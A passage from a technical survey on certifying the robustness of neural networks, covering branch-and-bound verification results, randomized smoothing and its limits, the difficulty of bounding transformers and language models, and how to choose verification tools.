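This success is weak evidence that verifiers can handle large image networks. With five inputs, a verifier can halve every input range and get 32 smaller boxes. Doing the same for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image would give about 10⁹²⁵ boxes, so the verifier has to split on unstable neurons instead, and there may be thousands of them. The ACAS Xu networks also have only about 13,000 parameters each, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 million for the CIFAR-100 networks in the competition and 138 million for VGGNet16.

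Zhou and colleagues' results on image benchmarks show how much remains unsolved. The table gives the share of instances that each method verified. The last column gives the highest share that any verifier could reach, given the known counterexamples.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With MIP cuts (GCP-CROWN) | BICCOS | Clipping and BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 71.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
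| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 88.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | – | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5% | – | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

On the small MNIST network, the best methods leave few instances without a proof or a counterexample. On CIFAR-100, 37 of 200 instances had neither, although cuts and clipping together added 12 proofs. Even Tiny ImageNet images are small by the standards of current vision systems.

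A longer time limit would probably settle only a few more of these instances. If most subproblems need further splits, each extra level of the tree doubles the work, so doubling the time adds only about one level. The earlier tests of β-CROWN fit this pattern. On the CIFAR-10 Base network, it solved over 90% of the properties within 10 seconds but left 3% unsolved after an hour.

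## Certifying large image classifiers by adding noise

Bound propagation and branch-and-bound work through a network layer by layer, which gets harder as the network grows. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works with networks of any size or design. But it certifies a new classifier instead of the original network. The new classifier runs the original network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer.

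Earlier researchers had already proved that such a majority vote is robust, but their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that the votes can justify. If $f$ is the original network, their smoothed classifier is

$$\hat f(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x + \eta) = c],$$

where η adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. This noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical $\ell_2$ length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1.

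### Where the radius comes from

Suppose the network gives class A to noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p$, which is above ½. An adversary then moves the input by δ. The proof works out how far the probability of A can fall in the worst case:

1. Moving the input moves the centre of the noise cloud by δ. Some noisy copies become more likely and others less likely, and the change depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of δ.
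2. The worst possible network gives A to exactly those copies whose probability falls most. They fill a half-space on the side away from δ.
3. The half-space must have probability $p$ before the move, so its boundary is at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse, so that for instance $\Phi^{-1}(0.975)$ is about 1.96.
4. The move brings the centre closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, which lowers the probability of A to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$.

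This probability stays above ½, and A therefore keeps its majority, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

A network with a flat decision boundary behaves exactly like the worst case, so nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone.

With many classes, class A can win with less than half the votes. If A has probability $p$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B))$. For $p = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.1$ this gives 0.58σ, whereas the simpler formula certifies no radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the difference matters most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over more classes.

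### Smoothing the two-input network

The original two-input network has a minimal distortion of 0.6 at (0, 0). The table shows what smoothing can certify there with 100,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.001.

| σ | Noisy copies classified correctly | Certified $\ell_2$ radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Practically all | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 99.2% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 60.3% | 0.25 |
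| 2 | 42.8% | None for the correct class |

At σ = 0.1 the classifier labels every noisy copy correctly, and the number of copies limits the certified radius. With more noise, it mislabels a growing share of the copies. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the same rise and fall in the radius. Increasing σ first enlarges the radius, but it also shrinks the region in which a class wins the vote, until that region disappears.

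At σ = 2 the smoothed network is wrong at (0, 0), since 57.2% of the copies get the wrong class. The procedure would still certify this answer, with a radius of about 0.34, because a certificate only guarantees that the answer stays the same within that radius, not that it is correct.

The smoothed and original networks can also classify the same input differently. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed network switches to the wrong class at about (0.55, 0), where the original is still right. In other cases smoothing helps. If the original network misclassifies a tiny pocket of inputs at distance 0.01, almost no noisy copies fall into it, and the smoothed network can have a certified radius of 1. The original is still vulnerable at distance 0.01, so an engineer who certifies the smoothed network but deploys the original has no guarantee.

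### The certification procedure

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how many get that class. The copies must be new, because the first 100 helped to choose the candidate and would make it look too good.
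3. Compute a lower confidence bound on $p$ that is too high with probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, using the bound for $p$. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is 2.29σ if 99,000 copies agree and 0.24σ if 60,000 agree. If 50,400 agree, the bound falls just below ½ and the procedure abstains, even though the candidate received the most votes.

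Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the lower bound on the top class's probability is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ, which is 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ about 24 million. For any fixed σ and number of copies, the certified accuracy therefore drops to zero at some radius, however robust the classifier is.

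A deployed system needs only the class, not the radius, so it can use fewer copies. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and accuracy was 65%. The system abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An adversary can exploit this with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can't change the true majority but can make the vote so close that the system keeps abstaining.

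### Results on ImageNet

An $\ell_2$ radius of 1 allows an adversary to change one colour value from 0 to 255, or 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. Certifying such radii requires the original network to recognise very noisy pictures, which ordinary networks can't do. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on noisy images. It reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5.

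*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) leaves the classifier as it is and puts a second network in front of it that removes the noise. The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it also covers a denoiser and a classifier together. The first denoisers were weak, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 33%. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise of many different strengths. They need only a few steps for each noisy copy:

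1. Diffusion models work with images of the form $\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\,\eta$, where η is standard normal noise and $a_t$ falls as the time step $t$ rises. Choose the step at which $(1 - a_t)/a_t = \sigma^2$, so that the noise strengths match.
2. Multiply the noisy copy by $\sqrt{a_t}$ and let the diffusion model estimate the clean picture in a single pass.
3. Classify the estimate with an ordinary image classifier.

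A diffusion model normally takes hundreds of passes to generate a picture, but a single pass worked better for removing noise before classification. Repeated passes produce sharper pictures by inventing details, which may belong to another class. Training the denoiser on many noise levels, as ordinary diffusion models are, also helps. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier was right on 72.3% of images after an ordinary diffusion model removed the noise, compared with 60.1% after a denoiser trained only at that level.

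At high noise, even a single denoising pass sometimes changes what the picture shows, and later work tries to deal with this. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) trains the classifier only on denoised pictures that still show the original object. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient steps to find noise that the denoiser handles badly, and trains the classifier on the results. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to both denoise and classify, so each noisy copy needs only one pass through one model.

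| Source and classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Noisy copies | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 100,000 | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues, BEiT-large | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning*, ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% | – | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues, rRCM-B-Deep | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – | 100,000 | 500 |
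| Hedayatnia and colleagues, BEiT-v2 base | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 10,000 | 100 |

The last row has the highest figures, but with only 100 test images, each is uncertain by up to about 9 points either way. Its two-point lead over the 2024 result at radius 0.5 could therefore be due to chance. The improvement at radius 3 is more convincing, because the earlier method of fine-tuning on denoised images reached only 22% on the same task in the same study.

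Lei and colleagues report that their method beats that of Carlini and colleagues at every radius, by 5.3 points on average. But they compared it with their own re-run of the earlier method, which used a smaller and less accurate classifier and scored 61.0% at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues' original result was 71.1%, well above that of Lei and colleagues' method. The newer method's clearest advantage is speed.

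### More noise, less accuracy

Each row of the table combines several classifiers because researchers usually report the best σ for each radius. Carlini and colleagues' results for each noise level show what a user would actually get.

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
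| 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

A user who wants some protection at radius 2 has to choose σ = 1 and accept 60.0% accuracy on unaltered images, although the classifier alone reaches 88.6%. (The same limit exposes a slip in the original 2019 paper, which lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice at radius 2. No certificate at that noise level can exceed 1.9, and later papers list the accuracy on unaltered images that belongs to σ = 1.)

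Choosing σ separately for each image would soften this trade-off, but an adversary might then change the image so that the system picks a different σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the certificate stays valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. A system can ensure this by choosing σ from a few fixed values and certifying that choice.

Some papers condense all radii into one number, the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a useless classifier can make this number arbitrarily large. For example, with ten equally common classes, a classifier that always outputs "cat" gives every noisy copy the same label, so every cat image gets a radius of 3.8σ and the average over all images is 0.38σ. With σ = 10, the average is 3.8,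 more than the 2.886 that Hedayatnia and colleagues report as the best result on MNIST. Certified accuracy at several radii, with σ stated, is much harder to inflate.

### Computing cost and false certificates

On ImageNet, each certificate took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take 64 days, which is why researchers test only 100 to 1,000 of them. Diffusion models make each noisy copy take longer to process. Lei and colleagues re-ran the method of Carlini and colleagues with 10,000 copies on an A800 graphics processor, and it took 3 minutes 52 seconds per image. DensePure, which denoises in several passes and takes several votes per copy, needed up to 52 minutes. Lei and colleagues' own smaller model needed 6 seconds and had a certified accuracy of 62.6% at radius 0.5. Their larger model, with 100,000 copies, took 1 minute 41 seconds.

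Attempts to avoid the sampling can lose the guarantee. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a network to predict the radius. For 19% to 23% of CIFAR-10 test images, the prediction exceeded the sampled radius, by roughly 30% on average, and there is no proof that the classifier is robust out to the larger radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network and reports nearly ten times faster certification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with higher certified accuracy. Its certificates apply to the real network only if they account for the approximation error.

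*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a deterministic method based on Lipschitz bounds, argues that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes far more samples. The second point seems overstated. When the vote is unanimous, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed to certify the same radius. But the error rate never reaches zero, so anyone who needs an absolute guarantee has to use a deterministic method.

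### Why $\ell_\infty$ radii are small

An $\ell_2$ certificate also covers a small $\ell_\infty$ ball. If all $d$ values change by ε, the $\ell_2$ distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the $\ell_\infty$ radius is the $\ell_2$ radius divided by $\sqrt d$. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt d$ is 388. The largest $\ell_2$ radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.9, which gives an $\ell_\infty$ radius of about 1.25/255. RobustBench uses an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet, which corresponds to an $\ell_2$ radius of 6.1. Certifying that radius would require σ of at least 1.6, even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label.

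The conversion shrinks the certified radius less on smaller images. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2.3/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at that $\ell_2$ radius with a network that classified 91.2% of unaltered images correctly. The best networks trained for bound propagation have about the same certified accuracy at 2/255 but classify only about 80% to 84% of unaltered images correctly, though they are also much smaller and trained on less data. At 8/255, bound propagation does better than smoothing, certifying about 35% of images. Smoothing would need an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74, and no method compared in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning* certified more than 30.4% even at 1.5.

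Several researchers asked in 2020 whether another kind of noise could do better. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, the certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt d$ whatever the distribution, so normal noise is about as good as any other of this kind. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that, for any noise distribution, the average squared noise must grow at least in proportion to $d\varepsilon^2$ for 99% of the pixels. They conclude that the noise eventually obscures the image as $d$ grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) credits *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020)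 with first noticing that the largest certifiable radius falls as the dimension rises.

Blum and colleagues' bound covers guarantees that must hold for every possible network with a given gap between the top two classes. It may not apply to a certificate that uses additional knowledge about the network, such as a limit on its slope. Also, an image can remain recognizable under noise that obscures its individual pixels. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into a 56 by 56 one and cuts the noise to a quarter. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that the larger image can tolerate four times the σ, which makes up for the fourfold increase in $\sqrt d$. The $\ell_\infty$ radius can thus stay the same as resolution increases, but extra resolution alone doesn't enlarge it.

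Another option is to smooth in fewer dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) first projects the image onto the directions in which the data vary most, which removes many directions an adversary could use. The 2024 paper on dual smoothing also adds noise in lower-dimensional spaces. Neither method has yet made smoothing a standard tool for $\ell_\infty$ certificates on ImageNet.

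### Other perturbations

For $\ell_1$ balls, changing the noise distribution helps a great deal. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports that uniform noise certified 59.4% of CIFAR-10 images at $\ell_1$ radius 1, while the better of two methods with Laplace noise certified 38.8%. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise.

The noise can also act on something other than individual pixels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes smoothing as a general operation that works with any random change whose distribution shifts in a known way when the adversary acts. The paper applies it to training labels. For brightness, a system can add the same random constant to all pixels. An adversary who brightens the picture only shifts the centre of that one-dimensional noise, so the formula gives a range of safe brightness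 shifts that doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

Rotation works in much the same way. If the system rotates each copy by a random angle with a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 99% of the copies get the same class, the formula gives a certified range of about 23 degrees in either direction. But the software interpolates the pixels each time it rotates a stored picture, so rotating twice gives a slightly different result from rotating once by the sum of the angles. A valid certificate must allow for this difference, for example by also covering a small $\ell_2$ error.

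## What can be verified in transformers and language models

Randomized smoothing works for any network architecture, but it adds noise to numerical inputs, which words are not. A verifier therefore usually has to bound a language model's layers to prove anything about it. Language models are transformers, which are much harder to bound than the ReLU networks in earlier sections.

### Why attention is hard to bound

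A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector. In an attention layer, every token collects information from the others:

1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$.
2. It computes a score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$ for each pair of tokens, up to a constant factor.
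3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, $p_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$.
4. The new vector for token $i$ is the weighted average $\sum_j p_{ij} v_j$.

Steps 2 and 4 multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If $x$ is at least $l_x$ and $y$ is at least $l_y$, then

$$xy \;\geq\; l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y,$$

and the error of this bound is $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$. Its largest value is the product of the widths of the two ranges. If both ranges double, this error quadruples, whereas the error of a ReLU's upper line only doubles when its limits do. Intervals are looser still. The product $(1 + x)(1 - x)$ never exceeds 1, but for $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5, intervals allow it to reach 2.25.

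Softmax causes similar losses. Suppose a token attends to two tokens whose scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, both lie between −0.55 and 0.55. Each weight then lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a range of 0.17 to 1.5, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the first weight as $1/(1 + e^{s_2 - s_1})$ gives the exact range, but a verifier that stores only the range of each weight still does not record that the weights sum to 1. If both tokens have the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, but the verifier computes a range of 0.5 to 1.5.

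Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. If the true standard deviation never falls below 0.5 but the verifier's loose bounds allow values as low as 0.1, the outputs can appear five times too large. The next attention layer multiplies these loose ranges together, so errors can grow faster with depth than in a ReLU network.

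Training the model to have a small Lipschitz constant has drawbacks. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that limits on this constant become very pessimistic when multiplied over many layers, and that they force a model to spread its attention too evenly. Some tasks, such as copying a particular name from earlier in a text, need nearly all the attention weight on a single token.

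### Splitting curves and products

Branch and bound can reduce these errors too, but unlike a ReLU, which becomes two straight pieces when split at zero, a curve is still curved after a split. For $x^2$ between −1 and 1, the straight upper line is up to 1 too high. After a split at 0, the line on each side is up to 0.25 too high. Further splits shrink the error without removing it, so proving a property that only just holds can take a huge number of splits.

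*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presented GenBaB, a method now part of α,β-CROWN. It works like β-CROWN, but it can split any neuron that feeds a nonlinear operation, at any point in the neuron's range. If the neuron feeds several operations, such as a product and an exponential, narrowing its range tightens the bounds on all of them.

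The middle of the range is often a poor place to split. For the exponential function between 0 and 4, the area between the best lines bounding it above and below is 81.6. Splitting at 2 reduces the total area to 24.8, but splitting at 2.6 reduces it to 18.9, because the curve bends most at the upper end. GenBaB computes good splitting points for many possible ranges in advance and stores them in a table. This took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, and the same table can be used for every image.

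GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would raise the final bound. The older BaBSR rule stops its estimate just before the split neuron and ignores the remaining terms. GenBaB replaces those terms with linear bounds stored from the first pass, which express the neuron directly in terms of the network's inputs. On a CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations, α,β-CROWN without splitting proved 4 of 100 hard images robust. Splitting in the middle with a generalised BaBSR rule raised this to 9, switching to the new choice of neurons raised it to 56, and adding the stored splitting points raised it to 60. On the largest network with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, however, the new choice of neurons lowered the number of proofs from 39 to 36, and the stored splitting points only brought it back to 39.

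Shi and colleagues also tested four vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255, which allows each colour value to change by one brightness level. They left out images for which PGD found an adversarial example or plain CROWN proved robustness. Each attention layer has several heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with different weights.

| Method | 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 layer, 6 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 6 heads |
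|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepT, a specialised transformer verifier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 1 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Splitting ReLUs only | 47 | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| GenBaB | 49 | 72 | 65 | 56 |
| Images tested | 67 | 92 | 72 | 69 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from splitting the ReLUs in these transformers. Also splitting the products, quotients and exponentials verifies only one or two more images per network. The experiment is therefore good evidence that verifiers can handle very small transformers, but weak evidence that splitting attention helps much.

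### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 come from the same line of work and are just as small. Ladner and colleagues list two networks, with two and three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The networks divide a CIFAR-10 image into 4 or 16 patches and classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. The proposers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers to them.

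The benchmark again uses ε = 1/255 and leaves out the easiest images and those with known counterexamples. With 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robust. (Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as verified, but a benchmark with almost no known counterexamples can't expose false proofs.)

VGG16, the image classifier in another benchmark of the same competition, has 138 million parameters, about 1,900 times as many. Yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, and three other tools proved at least 15 each. The tools succeeded mainly because VGG16 has no attention and consists mostly of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, and because some of the instances change only a few pixels. They also had more time, 20 minutes per instance on average.

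Each filter in VGG16's first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 9 positions. With 64 filters, that makes at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The rest keep their exact values, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate them, though the change spreads to more neurons in later layers. Other instances allow all 150,528 input values to change. The benchmark's description gives no radius for these, so the perfect score doesn't show that VGG16 withstands noise of any useful size.

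The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The difficulty also depends on how many inputs can change, the perturbation radius, the kinds of operation in the network and how it was trained. A small transformer with 3,072 changing inputs can be harder to verify than a huge convolutional network with one changing pixel.

### Why a ball fits text badly

Every point in a ball around an image is at least roughly another image, but text doesn't vary continuously, because a model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A small ball around a token's vector usually contains no other token, so a proof for that ball covers only the original text. A ball large enough to contain a synonym also contains countless vectors that correspond to no token, and the verifier must prove the property for all of them.

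Distance is also a poor measure of how much an edit changes meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one token and can reverse its meaning. A program that checks whether brackets match must change its answer when one bracket in a balanced string changes, so robustness to that edit would be a fault. Conversely, "The flight leaves at noon" and "Departure is at 12:00" mean nearly the same thing but share few tokens. An evaluator who allows every small edit therefore includes some that should change the output, and still misses paraphrases that should leave it unchanged.

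Listing every text of even ten tokens is infeasible, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier which can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all, because the property being verified might fail only on the last one. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs, such as all strings that follow a given pattern, which a verifier can analyse without listing its members.

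### Proofs for word substitutions

Lists of allowed synonyms provide some of this structure. If a classifier adds up one score per word, the worst choice for each word doesn't depend on the others. In the earlier example of a sentence with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each, an exact answer then takes only 60 scores, one for each original word and synonym. This method isn't exact for a transformer, because attention lets every word affect the contribution of every other.

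Verifiers deal with this by enclosing the vectors of each word and its synonyms in a box or zonotope and propagating these sets through the network. Researchers have used zonotopes to certify transformer classifiers for long texts in which every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. Trying all combinations would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Such a certificate covers every combination of the listed synonyms, but not unlisted synonyms or changes in word order, and it is only useful if the listed words are interchangeable in that sentence.

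Inserting or deleting a word is harder to certify against because it shifts the position of every later word, and a transformer's output depends on those positions. Researchers have extended certification to these edits by tracking which positions each word can occupy.

Formal verification of neural networks began in computer vision, as Casadio et al. note in their work on text models, and there are still few benchmarks for text. In the safeNLP benchmark, tools verify only a small classifier of sentence vectors, not a transformer. In 2026 two tools settled all 1,080 of its instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a vector, however, and may not correspond to any sentence.

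### Guarantees for language models

A few papers from 2026 apply verification to models that generate text, and their guarantees are quite different. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether a small change to the token vectors can alter a model's output. The largest model it covers is GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters), for which the output is the next token. Detailed bounds for all 50,257 possible next tokens would require too much computation, so the method computes them only for a limited number of candidates.

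The method's bounds include an empirical estimate, which it multiplies by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002, but tests found that the factor was sometimes too small. With a factor of 2, the certified share at that radius fell to 40%, and the tests found no errors in 450 combinations of sample and radius. These combinations cover only 150 different samples, so even if the tests catch every error, the true error rate could be up to 2%, at 95% confidence.

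These results are therefore closer to CLEVER's estimates than to a sound verifier's proofs. They are also narrow, because a radius of 0.002 very likely contains no other token and each certificate covers only one next token after one text. If 40% of tokens were certified, and the certificates for successive tokens were independent, only about one answer in 10,000 would have its first ten tokens all certified.

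*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner et al., 2026) verifies language models with zonotopes in the toolbox CORA. Like most verifiers for large networks, the method is sound but incomplete. It can prove that a property holds for every vector in the starting set, but a failed proof doesn't show whether the property holds. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, from the team behind NeuralSAT. Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026) present it as a step towards an abstract domain (a way of representing sets of values, such as boxes or zonotopes) for large GPT models.

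Other guarantees concern randomness in the output rather than changes to the input. Language models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on another. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) studies a specialised GPT-2 model that turns the description of a part into an ordered list of operations. The model had 100% accuracy on its test set, but that figure doesn't measure the probability of sampling a wrong sequence.

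The method represents generation as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and computes a certified interval for the probability that the output meets a specification. For example, suppose that the explored branches of a tree of possible outputs contain acceptable sequences with a total probability of 95% and unacceptable ones with 1%. The unexplored 4% could be acceptable or unacceptable, so the probability of an unacceptable output lies between 1% and 5%. Exploring more of the tree narrows the interval. The paper's method refines its interval step by step, and for a specification that fails, it also finds the most probable sequence that violates it.

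If the interval is 1% to 5%, a factory that runs the model 1,000 times on this input should expect 10 to 50 unacceptable lists. The interval doesn't apply if someone rewords the description.

None of these methods proves that a general-purpose chatbot will refuse a harmful request however it is worded. The largest current models have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2, and nobody has a precise definition of "every wording of this request" to give to a verifier.

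### What testing can show

Developers of deployed language models therefore rely on testing. They run each new version on fixed sets of prompts, ask specialists to look for prompts that produce forbidden answers, and use other models to automate part of the search. They then report how often the attempts succeed. Many also invite outside testers and monitor how people use the model after release.

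A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, and anyone with access to the same version can check it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model has none, even for small networks with precisely defined inputs. The VNN-COMP benchmark SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its proposers made hard for standard attacks to find. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples in 45 of its 60 instances, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches with PGD, found none. The PGD results alone would have given no sign that most of these properties were false.

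Random testing gives a more precise figure, but again only for the average case. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use produce no forbidden answer, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such prompts would produce one. An adversary can still keep trying unusual prompts until one works.

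## Choosing a tool, a time limit and a way to report

Each method in the earlier sections supports a different claim about a network, so an evaluator should decide what to claim before choosing a tool. The table compares the main families. The times come from experiments on hardware from 2017 to 2026 and give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | What it returns | Strength of the result | Typical time per input | Size of network |
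|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks (PGD, AutoAttack) | A counterexample or nothing | A counterexample is certain, a failed search proves nothing | Seconds to minutes | Any size, if the gradients are useful |
| CLEVER | An estimated radius | No guarantee | 24 to 74 minutes for one wrong class on ImageNet | Large image classifiers |
| Conformal verification | A limit on the share of random inputs that fail | Holds with a stated confidence, but not against an adversary | About 2 minutes for a small object detector | Any network that runs quickly |
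| Bound propagation | Verified or unknown | Proof | Up to about a minute | Millions of parameters, mostly after certified training |
| Branch and bound | Verified, falsified or unknown | Proof or counterexample | About a second for ACAS Xu, minutes to hours for image networks | A few million parameters, or more if few pixels change |
| Mixed-integer programming | The same, or the exact $r^*$ | Proof or counterexample | Seconds to 20 minutes or more | Hundreds of ReLUs, or about 100,000 after certified training |
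| Randomized smoothing | A class and an $\ell_2$ radius for the smoothed classifier | Wrong with a small stated probability, often 0.1% | 6 seconds to 4 minutes on ImageNet | Any size |

Only bound propagation, branch and bound, and mixed-integer programming can prove that a network is robust as deployed. If the network is too large for them, an engineer can replace it with one trained for provable bounds, which lowers accuracy, or deploy a smoothed version, which needs many passes per prediction. Otherwise the engineer has to report accuracy under attack and say that it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

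### The usual order of work

Evaluators normally start with the methods that take the least time:

1. Run the network on the unaltered inputs and set aside those it misclassifies.
2. Attack the remaining inputs. Every counterexample settles one of them.
3. Compute linear bounds for the inputs that survive. Every bound of zero or higher settles one more.
4. Run branch and bound on the rest, up to a time limit.

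Many verifiers follow a similar order internally. NNV, for example, first tries random inputs, then computes loose bounds, then tighter ones, and finally runs an exact analysis where possible, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

It can be faster to swap steps 2 and 3. Suppose an attack takes $a$ seconds and settles a share $p$ of the inputs, while computing bounds takes $b$ seconds and settles a share $q$. No input can have both a counterexample and a proof, so attacking first takes $a + (1-p)b$ seconds per input on average, and computing bounds first takes $b + (1-q)a$. Attacking first is faster if

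$$\frac{a}{p} < \frac{b}{q}.$$

In the safeNLP benchmark, 61% of the instances have counterexamples, which favours attacking first. On a network trained for provable bounds, an attack might take 2 seconds and settle 10% of inputs, while computing bounds might take half a second and settle 60%. If the second method runs only on the inputs the first leaves unsettled, computing bounds first would take an average of 1.3 seconds per input, compared with 2.45 for attacking first.

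Starting the software also takes time. Ladner and colleagues measured a minimum of 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN on trivial networks. An evaluator who restarts it for each of 10,000 images would spend almost 16 hours on start-up alone, so processing many images in one run is better.

### The 2026 competition

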